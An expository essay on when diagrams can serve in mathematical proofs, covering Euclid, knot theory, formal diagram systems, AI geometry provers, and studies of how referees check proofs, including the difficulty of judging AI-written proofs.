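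The two circles still cross if they are badly drawn. Larvor imagines them shaped like tomatoes. The second curve still passes through A, which is inside the first curve, and around the far side of B, where it is outside the first curve. To get from inside to outside and back, it has to cross the first curve twice.

Panza (2012), in *The twofold role of diagrams in Euclid's plane geometry*, notes that none of Euclid's stated definitions, postulates or common notions guarantees that the circles meet. A modern critic can describe a plane in which they don't. Suppose A is at (0, 0), B is at (1, 0), and the plane contains only points whose coordinates are ratios of whole numbers. The crossing point C would have to be at height √3/2, which is not such a ratio, so the circles pass through each other without sharing a point. Larvor replies that lines in Euclid's geometry have no such gaps, since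 lines and their intersections are its basic objects. A modern geometer would instead add an axiom. Either way, readers must agree on what a drawn line stands for before they can conclude from the figure that C exists.

Restricting readers to co-exact features doesn't prevent every error, because some errors are about co-exact features, such as the false belief in the isosceles proof that P is inside the triangle. Manders therefore also requires the figure to follow the stated construction, and the proof to split into cases when a construction can turn out in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* gives the example of dropping a perpendicular from a corner of a triangle to the opposite side. If all three angles are acute, the perpendicular lands on the side, but if one is obtuse, it may land on the side's extension. Proposition I.1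 needs no such split because line segments differ only in length and position, so one figure has the right shape for all of them.

Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022), in *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I*, question the distinction between exact and co-exact features. They present a model of a geometry that keeps straight lines and equal angles but violates Euclid's parallel postulate, which states when two lines must meet. Whether lines cross is supposed to be co-exact, but a drawing can't show a crossing far off the page, so Euclid needed a postulate to establish that such lines meet.

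### Knot diagrams and their rules

A mathematical knot is a closed curve in space that doesn't touch itself, like a rope with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if someone could turn one into the other by bending, stretching and moving it, without cutting it or passing one strand through another. It can be very hard to tell by eye whether two knots are the same, even when one is a plain loop and the other is that loop tangled up.

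De Toffoli and Giardino (2014), in *Forms and Roles of Diagrams in Knot Theory*, distinguish an illustration of a knot from a knot diagram. An illustration is a picture of a rope, and nothing settles how a mathematician may alter it. A knot diagram follows fixed conventions. It is a flat projection of the knot with a finite number of crossings, at each of which exactly two strands cross, and a gap in the line marks the lower strand. Mathematicians may then change it with three moves, named after Kurt Reidemeister:

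- Move I adds or removes a small loop in a strand.
- Move II slides one strand under another, or back out again.
- Move III slides a strand under a place where two others cross.

Reidemeister's theorem states that two diagrams represent the same knot exactly when some finite sequence of these moves turns one into the other. Bending the lines without changing any crossing is always allowed. A producer who claims that a messy diagram is really a plain loop can publish the sequence of diagrams, and a reader can check that each differs from the one before by a permitted move. Experts often picture several moves as one, much as they skip steps in algebra, but a skeptic can ask for the steps in between.

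Failing to find a sequence doesn't prove that none exists. Mathematicians color a diagram of the trefoil, the simplest genuine knot, to show that it can't be untangled. An arc is a stretch of line from one gap to the next. A diagram is 3-colorable if each arc can take one of three colors so that at least two colors appear and, at every crossing, the three arcs that meet are either all the same color or all different. The usual trefoil diagram has three crossings and three arcs, and all three arcs meet at every crossing, so coloring them red, green and blue works. A plain circle has only one arc, so it can't have two colors.

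We still have to check that the moves never change whether a diagram is 3-colorable. Move I splits one arc in two, and one of the new arcs meets the new crossing twice. Two of the three colors at that crossing are the same, so the third must match, and both pieces keep the old color. For Move II, suppose a blue strand slides under a red one. The part that comes out on the other side becomes green, and the strand is blue again once it has passed back under. Move III requires checking a few more cases of the same kind. So no sequence of moves can turn the trefoil, which is 3-colorable, into a circle, which isn't.

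The reader can do all of this on her own copy of the diagram, even if she draws it roughly. She still needs Reidemeister's theorem, which is proved separately, to extend the result from diagrams to knots in space.

### Can the picture itself be part of the proof?

The philosopher John Burgess suspects diagrams are either illustrations or abbreviations for something words could express, though more clumsily. De Toffoli (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Mathematical Diagrams?*, replies that some diagrams are a notation, like algebra. Rules determine which of these diagrams are well formed and which changes to them are allowed. Readers can recognize their meaningful features, copy them reliably and reason with them.

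One of her examples concerns the Möbius band, the loop made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. In her notation it is a rectangle with arrows on its left and right sides, pointing in opposite directions to show that the sides join with a twist. Cutting the band along its center line divides the rectangle into an upper and a lower strip. Because of the twist, the right end of the upper strip joins the left end of the lower one. Turning the lower strip upside down and gluing these two ends gives one long strip. The arrows on its remaining ends point the same way, so it closes up into an ordinary cylinder. De Toffoli adds that the argument doesn't show how the cylinder sits in space. Cutting a real paper band gives a twisted loop, but the notation leaves out twists that don't affect the surface itself.

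Mathematicians can also write such diagrams as strings of letters, one letter for each edge. De Toffoli argues that replacing the diagrams with these strings would produce a different proof, because a reader would lose the overview that makes the original easy to follow. This argument relies on a test that counts two proofs as different rather easily, and Burgess had already granted that words would be harder to take in. De Toffoli's case that readers can reason reliably with these diagrams doesn't depend on this argument.

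De Toffoli and Larvor also disagree about where this reliability comes from. According to *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning*, De Toffoli thinks it must be possible to state a diagram's content, and the operations on it, in a finite list of propositions. Larvor thinks a method such as Euclid's has its own logic and doesn't need to be expressible in this way. Logicians have built formal systems that use diagrams in place of sentences and have proved that the systems' rules are sound, which counts against Tennant's view that only sentences belong in a proof.

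James Robert Brown goes much further, claiming that a picture can be a proof by itself. This view is rare even among people who like such pictures. Roger Nelsen, who edited the collection *Proofs without Words*, wrote in it that proofs without words "are not really proofs". One of Brown's examples is the intermediate value theorem, which says that if a continuous function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between. In a graph, an unbroken curve that starts below the axis and ends above it clearly has to cross it, and Brown thinks nobody could be more certain of anything. Bernard Bolzano proved the theorem in 1817 without a picture, from what mathematicians now call the completeness of the real numbers, meaning roughly that they have no gaps. Brown thinks instead that the picture establishes the theorem, and that the theorem then helps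 to confirm completeness, much as a successful prediction confirms a theory in physics.

Marcus Giaquinto has two replies. The first is that some continuous functions are so jagged that nobody could draw their graphs, so the picture doesn't cover them. The second, which seems decisive, is that the graph of x² − 2 looks the same whether x ranges over all real numbers or only over fractions. Either way, the curve appears to cross the axis between 1 and 2. But no fraction has a square of exactly 2, so among the fractions the function is never zero. The same picture would therefore "prove" a false statement as well as a true one, and distinguishing them requires a fact about the real numbers.

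### Checking a figure without trusting whoever drew it

The examples suggest three conditions that a proof with a figure must meet to be transferable. First, the producer and the reader must share rules for what the figure represents and how it may be used, or the producer could invent a convenient move. Second, the conclusion must still hold when the reader redraws the figure from the written description, or it may depend on an accidental feature of one drawing. Third, the argument must cover every case of the theorem, including those that look different from the figure.

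| Argument | Agreed rules | Survives redrawing | Covers all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All triangles are isosceles | Yes, for congruent triangles | No, P moves outside | No, the figure fits no triangle with unequal AB and AC |
| Sum of odd numbers | Yes, counting by layers | Yes | Yes, with the step from k to k + 1 |
| Euclid I.1 | Yes, if lines have no gaps | Yes | Yes, all segments have the same shape |
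| Trefoil is knotted | Yes, coloring and Reidemeister moves | Yes | Yes, by Reidemeister's theorem |
| Cutting a Möbius band | Yes, cutting and gluing | Yes | Yes, only one surface is involved |
| Intermediate value theorem | No, the picture doesn't fix which numbers exist | Yes | No, some functions can't be drawn |

Larvor's own conditions overlap with these. He asks that the diagrams be easy to draw, that their information not depend on measurement, and that mathematicians be able to relate the reasoning to other methods. He doesn't claim that meeting his conditions guarantees a valid proof, and they don't include a separate test for missing cases.

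Redrawing a figure helps protect the reader from a producer who picked a misleading one, just as choosing new bases for a primality test helps when the producer picked the original bases. One careful drawing of a triangle with sides 6 and 4 is enough to expose the false proof that all triangles are isosceles. But if a claim holds in ten drawings, the reader has still checked only ten cases.

Experts overlook cases too. A well-known visual argument is meant to show that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. It convinces people because they imagine solids without holes or dents. A square picture frame with flat faces has a hole, and it can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. In 1813 Augustin-Louis Cauchy used an argument that changed the angles of a convex polygon one at a time. He overlooked that changing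 a single angle of a trapezoid can leave it with a dent, so that it is no longer convex.

Knot theory has a less clear-cut example. In 1923 James Alexander proved that any knot can be rearranged so that it always runs in the same direction around a central axis. In a modern retelling, the reader imagines sliding and flipping sections of rope until the knot does this. Larvor objects that the reader has only intuition to go on in believing that this works for every knot and eventually ends. Alexander's original version divides the rope into straight sections and replaces each one that runs the wrong way with two sides of a triangle around the axis. The reader can at least draw and check each replacement.

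## How can a computer check a proof made with diagrams?

A reader can check the coloring of a trefoil on her own rough drawing because she knows which features matter. Someone has to specify those features for a computer program. Logicians do this either by making the diagram itself a formal object, with exact rules for drawing and changing it, or by translating what it shows into sentences and checking those. Either way, the program works on a stored description, and the picture is only for the user.

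### Venn diagrams with rules

If no reptile is a mammal and some pets are reptiles, then some pets aren't mammals. Leonhard Euler illustrated arguments of this form with circles in 1768. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001), he needed three drawings for such premises, because they don't settle how pets and mammals overlap. John Venn's diagrams show every possible overlap from the start, and shading marks the empty regions. Charles Peirce added an x to mark a region that contains something. If that thing could be in any of several regions, each gets an x and a line joins them. In 1994 the logician Sun-Joo Shin gave diagrams of this kind exact rules, in a system called Venn-I.

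Rose-Hulman's *Diagrammatic Reasoning and Logic*, a set of course slides, lists the rules. With them, the argument takes five steps:

1. Draw overlapping curves for reptiles and mammals, and shade the overlap.
2. In a second diagram, draw overlapping curves for reptiles and pets, and put an x in the overlap.
3. Combine the two into one diagram with three curves. The mammal curve now cuts the overlap of reptiles and pets in two, and the premises don't say directly which part holds the pet reptile. Each part therefore gets an x, with a line between them.
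4. One x is in a shaded region, where nothing exists. Erase it. The other x stays, inside reptiles and pets but outside mammals.
5. Erase the reptile curve, along with any shading that no longer fills a whole region. This leaves curves for mammals and pets, with an x among the pets that aren't mammals.

A program can do all this without an image of the curves. Three curves divide the page into eight regions, so the program can store the diagram as a list of eight entries and treat each rule as a permitted change to the list.

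Shin proved that Venn-I is sound, meaning its rules never lead from true diagrams to a false one, and complete, meaning the rules can derive any diagram that follows from others. Someone checking another person's proof mainly needs soundness. Shin's thesis, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation*, presents soundness as an answer to the worry that diagrams lead to fallacies.

Some ways of drawing groups are unsound. Suppose four people each belong to three of four clubs, and each is missing from a different one. Any three clubs then share a member, but nobody belongs to all four. Circles can't represent this situation correctly if an overlap means that the clubs share a member. By Helly's theorem, four circles must all share a point if every three of them do, so the drawing would show a person in all four clubs when there is none. Venn diagrams avoid this problem because an overlap means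 that someone is in it only if it is marked with an x.

Shin's systems also can't express most mathematics. The stronger one, Venn-II, can join whole diagrams with "or", but it covers only monadic predicate logic, which describes properties of single things. It can't express relations between things, as in "every number is smaller than some other number". Combining diagrams with sentences can still be useful. *A Brief Proof of the Full Completeness of Shin's Venn Diagram Proof* (Miller, 2006) translates the diagrams into sentences and extends completeness to infinite collections of diagrams in five lines. The earlier proof, which used diagrams throughout, took eight pages.

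### String diagrams and homotopy.io

String diagrams are closer to current research. They describe processes that can run one after another or side by side, which mathematicians study as monoidal categories. A box stands for a process and the wires for its inputs and outputs. Suppose f acts on one wire and g on another. Write ⊗ for "alongside", a semicolon for "and then", and 1 for leaving a wire alone. The order of f and g makes no difference:

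(f ⊗ 1) ; (1 ⊗ g) = (1 ⊗ g) ; (f ⊗ 1)

In the diagram, f and g are boxes on parallel wires, and the equation amounts to sliding one past the other. André Joyal and Ross Street proved a theorem that justifies such moves. As *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (2009) states it, an equation follows from the axioms of monoidal categories if and only if one side's diagram can be deformed in the plane into the other's. Reidemeister's theorem plays the same role for knots. The survey notes that Joyal and Street's proof covers only deformations that keep every wire running from left to right throughout, so a deformation that bends a wire backward partway through needs a further argument.

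These slides are laborious in an ordinary proof assistant, because the user has to justify each one as a rewriting of a formula. *TensorRocq* (Caldwell, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for the proof assistant Rocq that convert the formulas into networks of connections and back. Rocq can then treat two formulas as equal when their diagrams differ only by a deformation. The tools come with formal proofs that they are correct.

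*homotopy.io* (Corbyn, Heidemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof assistant of the same name that runs in a web browser. The user builds a proof by clicking on diagrams and dragging their parts, with almost no formulas. The program handles higher categories, which have processes between processes, and so on through any number of dimensions.

One example is the Eckmann-Hilton argument, which shows that two operations of a certain kind can change places. The operations appear as two dots on an empty plane, with β above α. The user drags β down the right-hand side until it is level with α, and then further until it is below. The program records the movement in an extra dimension, where the paths of the two dots form a braid, and this braid is the proof.

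The program stores a diagram as a sequence of slices together with the changes from each slice to the next. When the user drags something, the program computes the new diagram and breaks it into small pieces. It accepts the move only if each piece matches one that the user's definitions allow. It calculates the coordinates for drawing last. The check doesn't use the drawing, so a misplaced point like the one in the isosceles proof can't affect it.

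The guarantee applies to the particular theory of higher categories that the program implements. Mathematicians conjecture that every higher category is equivalent to one of this kind, but Corbyn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a proof was out of reach. They left knot theory and a connection to more conventional proof assistants for future work.

### Euclid's figures as lists of facts

*A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) instead presents a system called E, in which the diagram is a list of assertions about position, such as that b is between a and c, or that a is inside a circle. Manders calls such facts co-exact. Equalities between lengths or between angles form a separate group, and further rules allow facts in one group to be used to derive facts in the other.

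Suppose a and b are points on a line L, while c and d are on opposite sides of it. The line through c and d meets L at a point e. Most people would draw a cross, with e between c and d and also between a and b. The formal system E can derive that e is between c and d, because they are on opposite sides of L, but not that e is between a and b, because e could be anywhere on L. The drawing alone doesn't show which of these facts follows from the construction, so a reader has to know how the producer constructed it.

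Nathaniel Miller's earlier system, FG, makes the user go through every arrangement that a construction could produce. This is safe, but the number of cases grows quickly. E keeps only what holds in all these arrangements, which is also closer to Euclid's practice. E is sound and complete for ruler-and-compass constructions.

The false proof that all triangles are isosceles would fail in E. It needs F to be between A and C, and a sound system can't derive something that is false in one of the cases it is supposed to cover. In Euclid's Proposition I.2, E requires a short argument that a certain point is inside a certain circle, but Avigad and colleagues know of no proof in the *Elements* where missing conditions of this kind require substantial changes.

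*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) introduced LeanEuclid, which implements a variant of E in Lean. Writing out every fact about position would make the proof hard to follow, so LeanEuclid uses an automatic solver to check whether these facts follow from the construction. A formal proof can then skip roughly the steps that Euclid left to the figure. LeanEuclid can also test whether two formal statements of a theorem are logically equivalent, which helps grade an AI system's translation against a person's.

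### AlphaGeometry and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, was the first widely known AI system to prove hard olympiad geometry problems. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and does algebra with angles and ratios. When the engine can't complete a proof, the language model proposes a new point or line and the engine tries again. The finished proof lists the added points, then a series of statements, each with the rule and earlier statements that justify it. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a useless extra point doesn't make the proof wrong.

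AlphaGeometry also keeps a numerical diagram, which gives every point coordinates. The engine uses it to check conditions that its rules need, such as two points being on the same side of a line. Euclid used figures for the same purpose, and the same problem arises: the coordinates describe only one example, so a reader of the symbolic proof still has to check whether the conditions hold in general.

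According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaGeometry performed at about the level of a silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and AlphaGeometry2 at gold level. A later system, HAGeo, also reached gold level. It uses simple rules of thumb instead of a neural network to add extra points to a diagram, namely midpoints, reflections and intersections. AlphaGeometry2's special language could express 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The problems it could not express include those with inequalities or three-dimensional figures.

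Newer work uses Lean and Mathlib instead of a special language. *Euclean* (2026) translated more than 177,000 geometry problems into Lean. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) went on to prove such statements with a program that plans a geometric argument and turns the harder steps into algebra with coordinates. Suppose the expressions p₁ to pₙ are all assumed to be zero, and the goal is to prove that q is zero. Outside software looks for multipliers c₁ to cₙ such that q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ. Finding them can be hard, but Lean only has to multiply out the right side and compare it with q, so a mistake in the outside software can't produce a false theorem.

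The MechGeo team had an AI system translate 43 past olympiad problems, and the program proved 29 of the translations. It refuted the other 14 with counterexamples, although the original problems are correct. Most of these 14 translations left out a condition that the intended figure makes obvious. One omitted the condition that the corners of a parallelogram don't all lie on a line, and the claim fails when they do. Once experts had added the missing conditions, the program proved all 14.

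People miss these omissions too. Three experts reviewed translations of 200 problems and judged 157 of them faithful, but the program then refuted 22 of those. The experts presumably pictured the intended figure as they read, so they didn't notice that the text allowed others.

### AI models that draw

Some AI models now draw on a figure while they reason. *Thinking with Constructions* (2026) found that a written instruction for an extra line and a picture of it worked better together than either did alone. *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models did with no extra lines, with lines they drew themselves, and with correct lines supplied by the researchers. The correct lines helped considerably, but the models' own lines often didn't, because errors in reading the figure, changing it and reasoning from it compounded.

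*MetaReason* (2026) has the model edit a structured description of the figure, for example by drawing a segment, marking an intersection or dropping a perpendicular. Redrawing the image instead tends to put points and lines in the wrong place. The approach is much like that of E and homotopy.io, which also rely on the description rather than the image. Editing the description makes the drawing accurate, but the model's conclusions about the figure still need checking.

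### What translation leaves out

Avigad and colleagues give an example of what a reader loses when a list of facts about position replaces a diagram. Points a and b are on a line, with c between them, d between a and c, and e between c and b. Is d between a and e? Working this out from the words takes some effort, but it is immediately clear from a sketch. The list holds the same information as the sketch, but the reader has to redraw the figure, at least in her head, to see why the next step follows.

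Using coordinates takes the reader further from the figure, so a person could confirm the algebra line by line and still not see why the theorem is true. Translating one 2008 olympiad problem into coordinates all at once would give 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables. MechGeo split the problem into eight smaller systems, which made the proof easier for the computer to find.

Translation can also make a picture proof clearer. *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion* (2022) describes a Lean proof that a sphere can be turned inside out, passing through itself but never creasing. In many places the published sources gave no explanation, except perhaps a picture. The formal version states exactly what each construction starts from and what it produces. Its authors expect most readers to still prefer a mental picture to the formal details, but to form one more easily after reading the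 precise statement.

### Picture proofs that are still costly

Even a small argument about a planar diagram can take a lot of work to formalize. Litterick, Vernitski and Woods (2025), in *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software*, place the numbers 0 to 3 around a circle and again around a larger one. Lines join 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the inner circle to 0, 1, 0 and 1 on the outer one. Any three of these lines can be drawn without crossing, but all four can't. Two published papers needed corrections because their authors had overlooked this case. The team got Lean to confirm a version of the example stated in terms of sequences. They then gave up on formalizing a short theorem about when checking three elements at a time is enough, because it would have taken too much work.

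Often the difficulty is that nobody has yet written the necessary definitions. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalized algebra problems, singles out exercises on constructing a regular 17-sided polygon. The algebra is manageable, but Lean had no ready-made definition of a straightedge-and-compass construction.

Low-dimensional topology, the study of knots and of spaces with up to four dimensions, has many such gaps, but AI systems have made them much cheaper to fill. Two teams formalized the Poincaré conjecture in Lean in 2026. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.2 million lines of code and a cost of about $25,000. Preparation took several months, and the main phase took just over two weeks. Nobody could read all the code, so mathematicians divided the proof into about 90 milestones and reviewed the statement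 of each.

These projects only partly test whether a computer can check picture proofs, because Perelman's argument relies mostly on equations that describe how a curved space changes over time, and the textbook that Zhang and colleagues followed sets out the argument in detail. The other project, *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton-Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Qin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), did draw on more visual material, including existing Lean work on closed curves in the plane and on cutting surfaces into triangles.

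Braids are a better example of what proof assistants lack. By Alexander's theorem, every knot can be turned into a closed braid, yet *Braid Groups in Lean* (November 2026) found no earlier formalization of the basic algebra of braids in any proof assistant. To formalize the modern, rope-sliding version of Alexander's proof, someone would also have to define a single slide and prove that the sliding eventually ends.

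## How reliably do mathematicians find errors, and how much do they rely on the author?

Most new proofs still reach journals as prose, and the journals rely on human readers to catch errors. Since the late 2000s, researchers have given mathematicians proofs to judge and asked editors and referees what they do. The results have not fully supported earlier claims by some philosophers and education researchers that expert readers almost always agree on whether a proof is valid and that they judge it without regard to its author.

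### Six short proofs

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University, and asked whether each was valid. Three contained clear mistakes. One of these tried to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the claim that any number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. This fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three faulty proofs, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, about the rate expected from guessing.

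The mathematicians split on the other three proofs, with 7, 5 and 6 of the 12 accepting them. The proof that only five accepted was meant to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. It goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. That step is valid because 3 is prime, but the proof leaves out this reason. The same step would fail with 4 in place of 3, since 2 × 2 is a multiple of 4 and 2 isn't. The five who accepted the proof presumably supplied the missing reason, and the seven who rejected it may have wanted it stated. Another of the three derived the integral of 1/x from a limit, and some readers objected that it didn't specify which definitions of e and the logarithm it assumed.

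Nobody in the expert group missed a clear mistake, and at least some of their disagreements were about how much a proof may leave out. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only 36 judgments by 12 people on proofs a few lines long. Even if the judgments were independent, experts who missed 8% of such mistakes would judge all 36 correctly about one time in twenty.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most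 didn't change their minds. More of them would probably have changed their minds if they had just overlooked a mistake, which suggests that they had a different standard for what counts as a complete proof.

Such borderline cases may not be typical. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who disagreed about whether a visual argument and a computer-assisted one were proofs. But they regarded both as atypical and largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. One competent reader's approval therefore means a lot for a short proof in a familiar style, but less for a proof that leaves a lot out, because another competent reader might have rejected it.

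### What experts look at

The Loughborough study also tracked the readers' eye movements. The mathematicians' eyes moved from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra moves were between neighboring lines. In the proof about primes, the researchers counted how often a reader looked back from a line to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this about 15 times more at steps that needed a justification than at steps that didn't, and students only 5 times more. Experts seem to focus on finding the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

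The eye-movement recordings didn't show mathematicians skimming a proof for its structure before checking the details, though many say they do this. On average, participants first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. One participant said that she normally scans ahead, but her recording showed that she hadn't. Short proofs may not need skimming, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence of it in research-level papers either. Studies of refereeing therefore warrant some caution, since they mostly rely on what referees and editors say.

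### What a famous name changes

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three online experiments. In the first, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates rated how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0% to 100%. The arguments were informal reasoning by the mathematician Timothy Gowers about the digits of π, a picture by J. E. Littlewood supporting a theorem about fixed points, and a textbook proof by induction. The computer chose at random whether to show each person an argument's source.

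Gowers's name raised the average rating by 8 percentage points. Littlewood's name raised the mathematicians' ratings of the picture by 17 points, but not the students'. Many of the students who left comments said that a picture isn't a proof. People rated the induction proof at around 80% whether or not the textbook was named.

The second experiment gave 71 American mathematicians a harder proof by George Pólya, in case the first proof had been too easy or a textbook didn't carry enough authority. Pólya is about as famous as Gowers and Littlewood, but his name made no difference either. In the third experiment, 214 mathematicians were told to use only the information in the argument, and the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised the ratings.

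Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name matters only when the reader still has doubts after reading the argument. That fits all three experiments, but Pólya's proof was short enough to read during an online survey. A referee who has spent two days on a 50-page paper will often still have doubts, so the author's name could easily influence her, even if the paper gives a conventional proof.

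### What referees check

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and got 13 replies. Of the 11 editors who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted the referee to check every proof in detail and five wanted the referee to check some of them. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, they would be happy if the referee checked some. On average, the editors guessed that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. One editor said that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known, but insisted on a full check for good results from less familiar authors.

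*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with editors, and more than 100 referee reports. Refereeing a mathematics paper takes about eight to ten hours on average, compared with two to six in other disciplines, and sometimes takes weeks. Journals usually ask only one referee because the work is too much to duplicate.

The interviewees said they don't read every line with equal care. They look for the step where earlier attempts got stuck. One said he would open a 70-page paper at page 37, because he had thought about the problem and knew the difficulty had to be there. They also look closely at results that seem too strong for the methods, and spend less time on parts that seem plausible. One referee found the first part of a 34-page paper so good that he simply believed the second. The philosopher Line Andersen interviewed seven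 mathematicians and found similar habits. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, adds that refereeing limits certain kinds of gaps that authors leave on purpose, so it influences what authors write as well as what journals accept.

Referees rarely find a definite mistake. More often they report a step they can't follow, and when the author tries to explain it, they sometimes discover that it doesn't work. Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, kept emailing questions to Wiles until he asked one that Wiles couldn't answer. That question exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof. But one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that neither of them believed, without finding a mistake.

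Referees also adjust their effort to the author, looking harder at papers by recent PhDs, by experts working outside their usual area and by people who have made mistakes before. The interviewees defended this as a way to save time, and one thought the system would break down if every paper got as much scrutiny as a new PhD's. They also knew it was risky, because a very good mathematician's mistakes can be hard to spot.

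Mathematicians find many mistakes only after refereeing, when someone, often the author, tries to use the result. One interviewee found a serious mistake in his own paper while correcting the final page proofs, after the referee had missed it. If nobody uses a paper, a mistake in it may never be found.

Geist and colleagues also measured how far referees agree with one another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. This weakly supports the view that refereeing is more objective in mathematics than in other fields. The referees were recommending whether to accept a paper, so they may have agreed about its importance as much as its correctness.

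### Kempe's swaps and the Kepler referees

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem. Other mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890.

Kempe considered the smallest map that needs five colors. Every map has a region with at most five neighbors. Without that region the map is smaller, so four colors can color the rest. Putting the region back is difficult when its neighbors already use all four colors.

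His solution was to swap colors. If one neighbor was red and another was blue, he started at the red one, found every region connected to it through touching red and blue regions, and swapped red and blue throughout this chain. The coloring was still correct. If the chain didn't include a blue neighbor, no neighbor was red any more, and the missing region could be red.

If the missing region has four neighbors, colored red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, this always works for at least one pair of opposite neighbors. When a chain connects the red neighbor to the blue one, it forms a ring with the missing region. The ring separates the green neighbor from the yellow one, so no green and yellow chain can connect them.

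If there are five neighbors, two of them share a color, say red. In some cases Kempe made two swaps, one to recolor each red neighbor. Each swap is valid on its own because a ring of other regions stops it from spreading too far. But the first swap can recolor part of the ring that the second depends on, and then two touching regions can both end up red. Heawood published a map on which this happens.

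A reader who checked the two swaps separately would have found nothing wrong with either. The line-by-line reading in the Loughborough study is a good way to find a missing reason between one step and the next, but it can miss a mistake like Kempe's, which appears only when a reader considers two steps together. Much of Kempe's proof was still useful. Heawood used its method to show that five colors are always enough, and Appel and Haken later built on it.

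The Kepler conjecture was the opposite case, a true theorem whose proof the referees couldn't certify. Thomas Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The journal appointed 12 referees instead of the usual one. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all of the computer calculations. The 99% was an expert judgment that they had no way of testing. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy, and the journal published the paper in 2005, nine years before Hales's team completed a formal proof.

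### Why AI-written text is harder to judge

Referees take shortcuts because checking a proof fully is so much work, and some of these shortcuts are reasonable when the author is human. Someone who writes fluent mathematics with correct notation has usually spent years learning the subject. Carelessness also tends to show in the writing. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees becomes suspicious when the writing turns sloppy or the level of detail suddenly changes, and then wants to check every word.

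A language model can write equally polished prose whether or not its argument is valid. The notation is correct, and a phrase such as "by standard arguments" appears where an expert would put it, even if no standard argument fills the gap. So a referee learns less from good writing than she used to and has fewer hints about which page to check first.

Reputation is also less useful for judging a proof written by an AI system. A human author has a track record in a particular field and will suffer if the proof turns out to be wrong. Editors hold the author fully responsible for correctness, and one editor asked who else could vouch for a result if its author wouldn't. But someone who submits an AI system's proof may not understand it well enough to vouch for it or to answer a referee's questions, and referees uncover some of the most serious mistakes by asking questions. Passing the questions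 on to the AI system may help, but it could reply with another fluent argument that needs checking.

A well-known mathematician's name on an AI-written paper is good evidence that the proof is correct only if she has checked it herself. An AI system's good track record is also a reason to take its next proof seriously. But a new version may behave differently from the old one, and readers can't tell how often the system fails unless someone publishes its failures as well as its successes.

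### When most of the submissions are wrong

The value of a reader's approval also depends on what share of the proofs she receives are correct. Suppose she passes 95% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. These figures are only illustrative, since none of the studies above measured such rates for research papers. The table shows the results for 1,000 proofs.

| Share of submissions that are correct | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Chance that a passed proof is correct |
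|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 97% |
| 50% | 475 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 76% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 26% |

The reader is equally careful in every row. She can rely on her verdict in the first row, but in the last, nearly three quarters of the proofs she passes are wrong. To get back to 97% of passed proofs being correct in the last row, she would have to pass only about one in 270 wrong proofs, instead of almost one in three.

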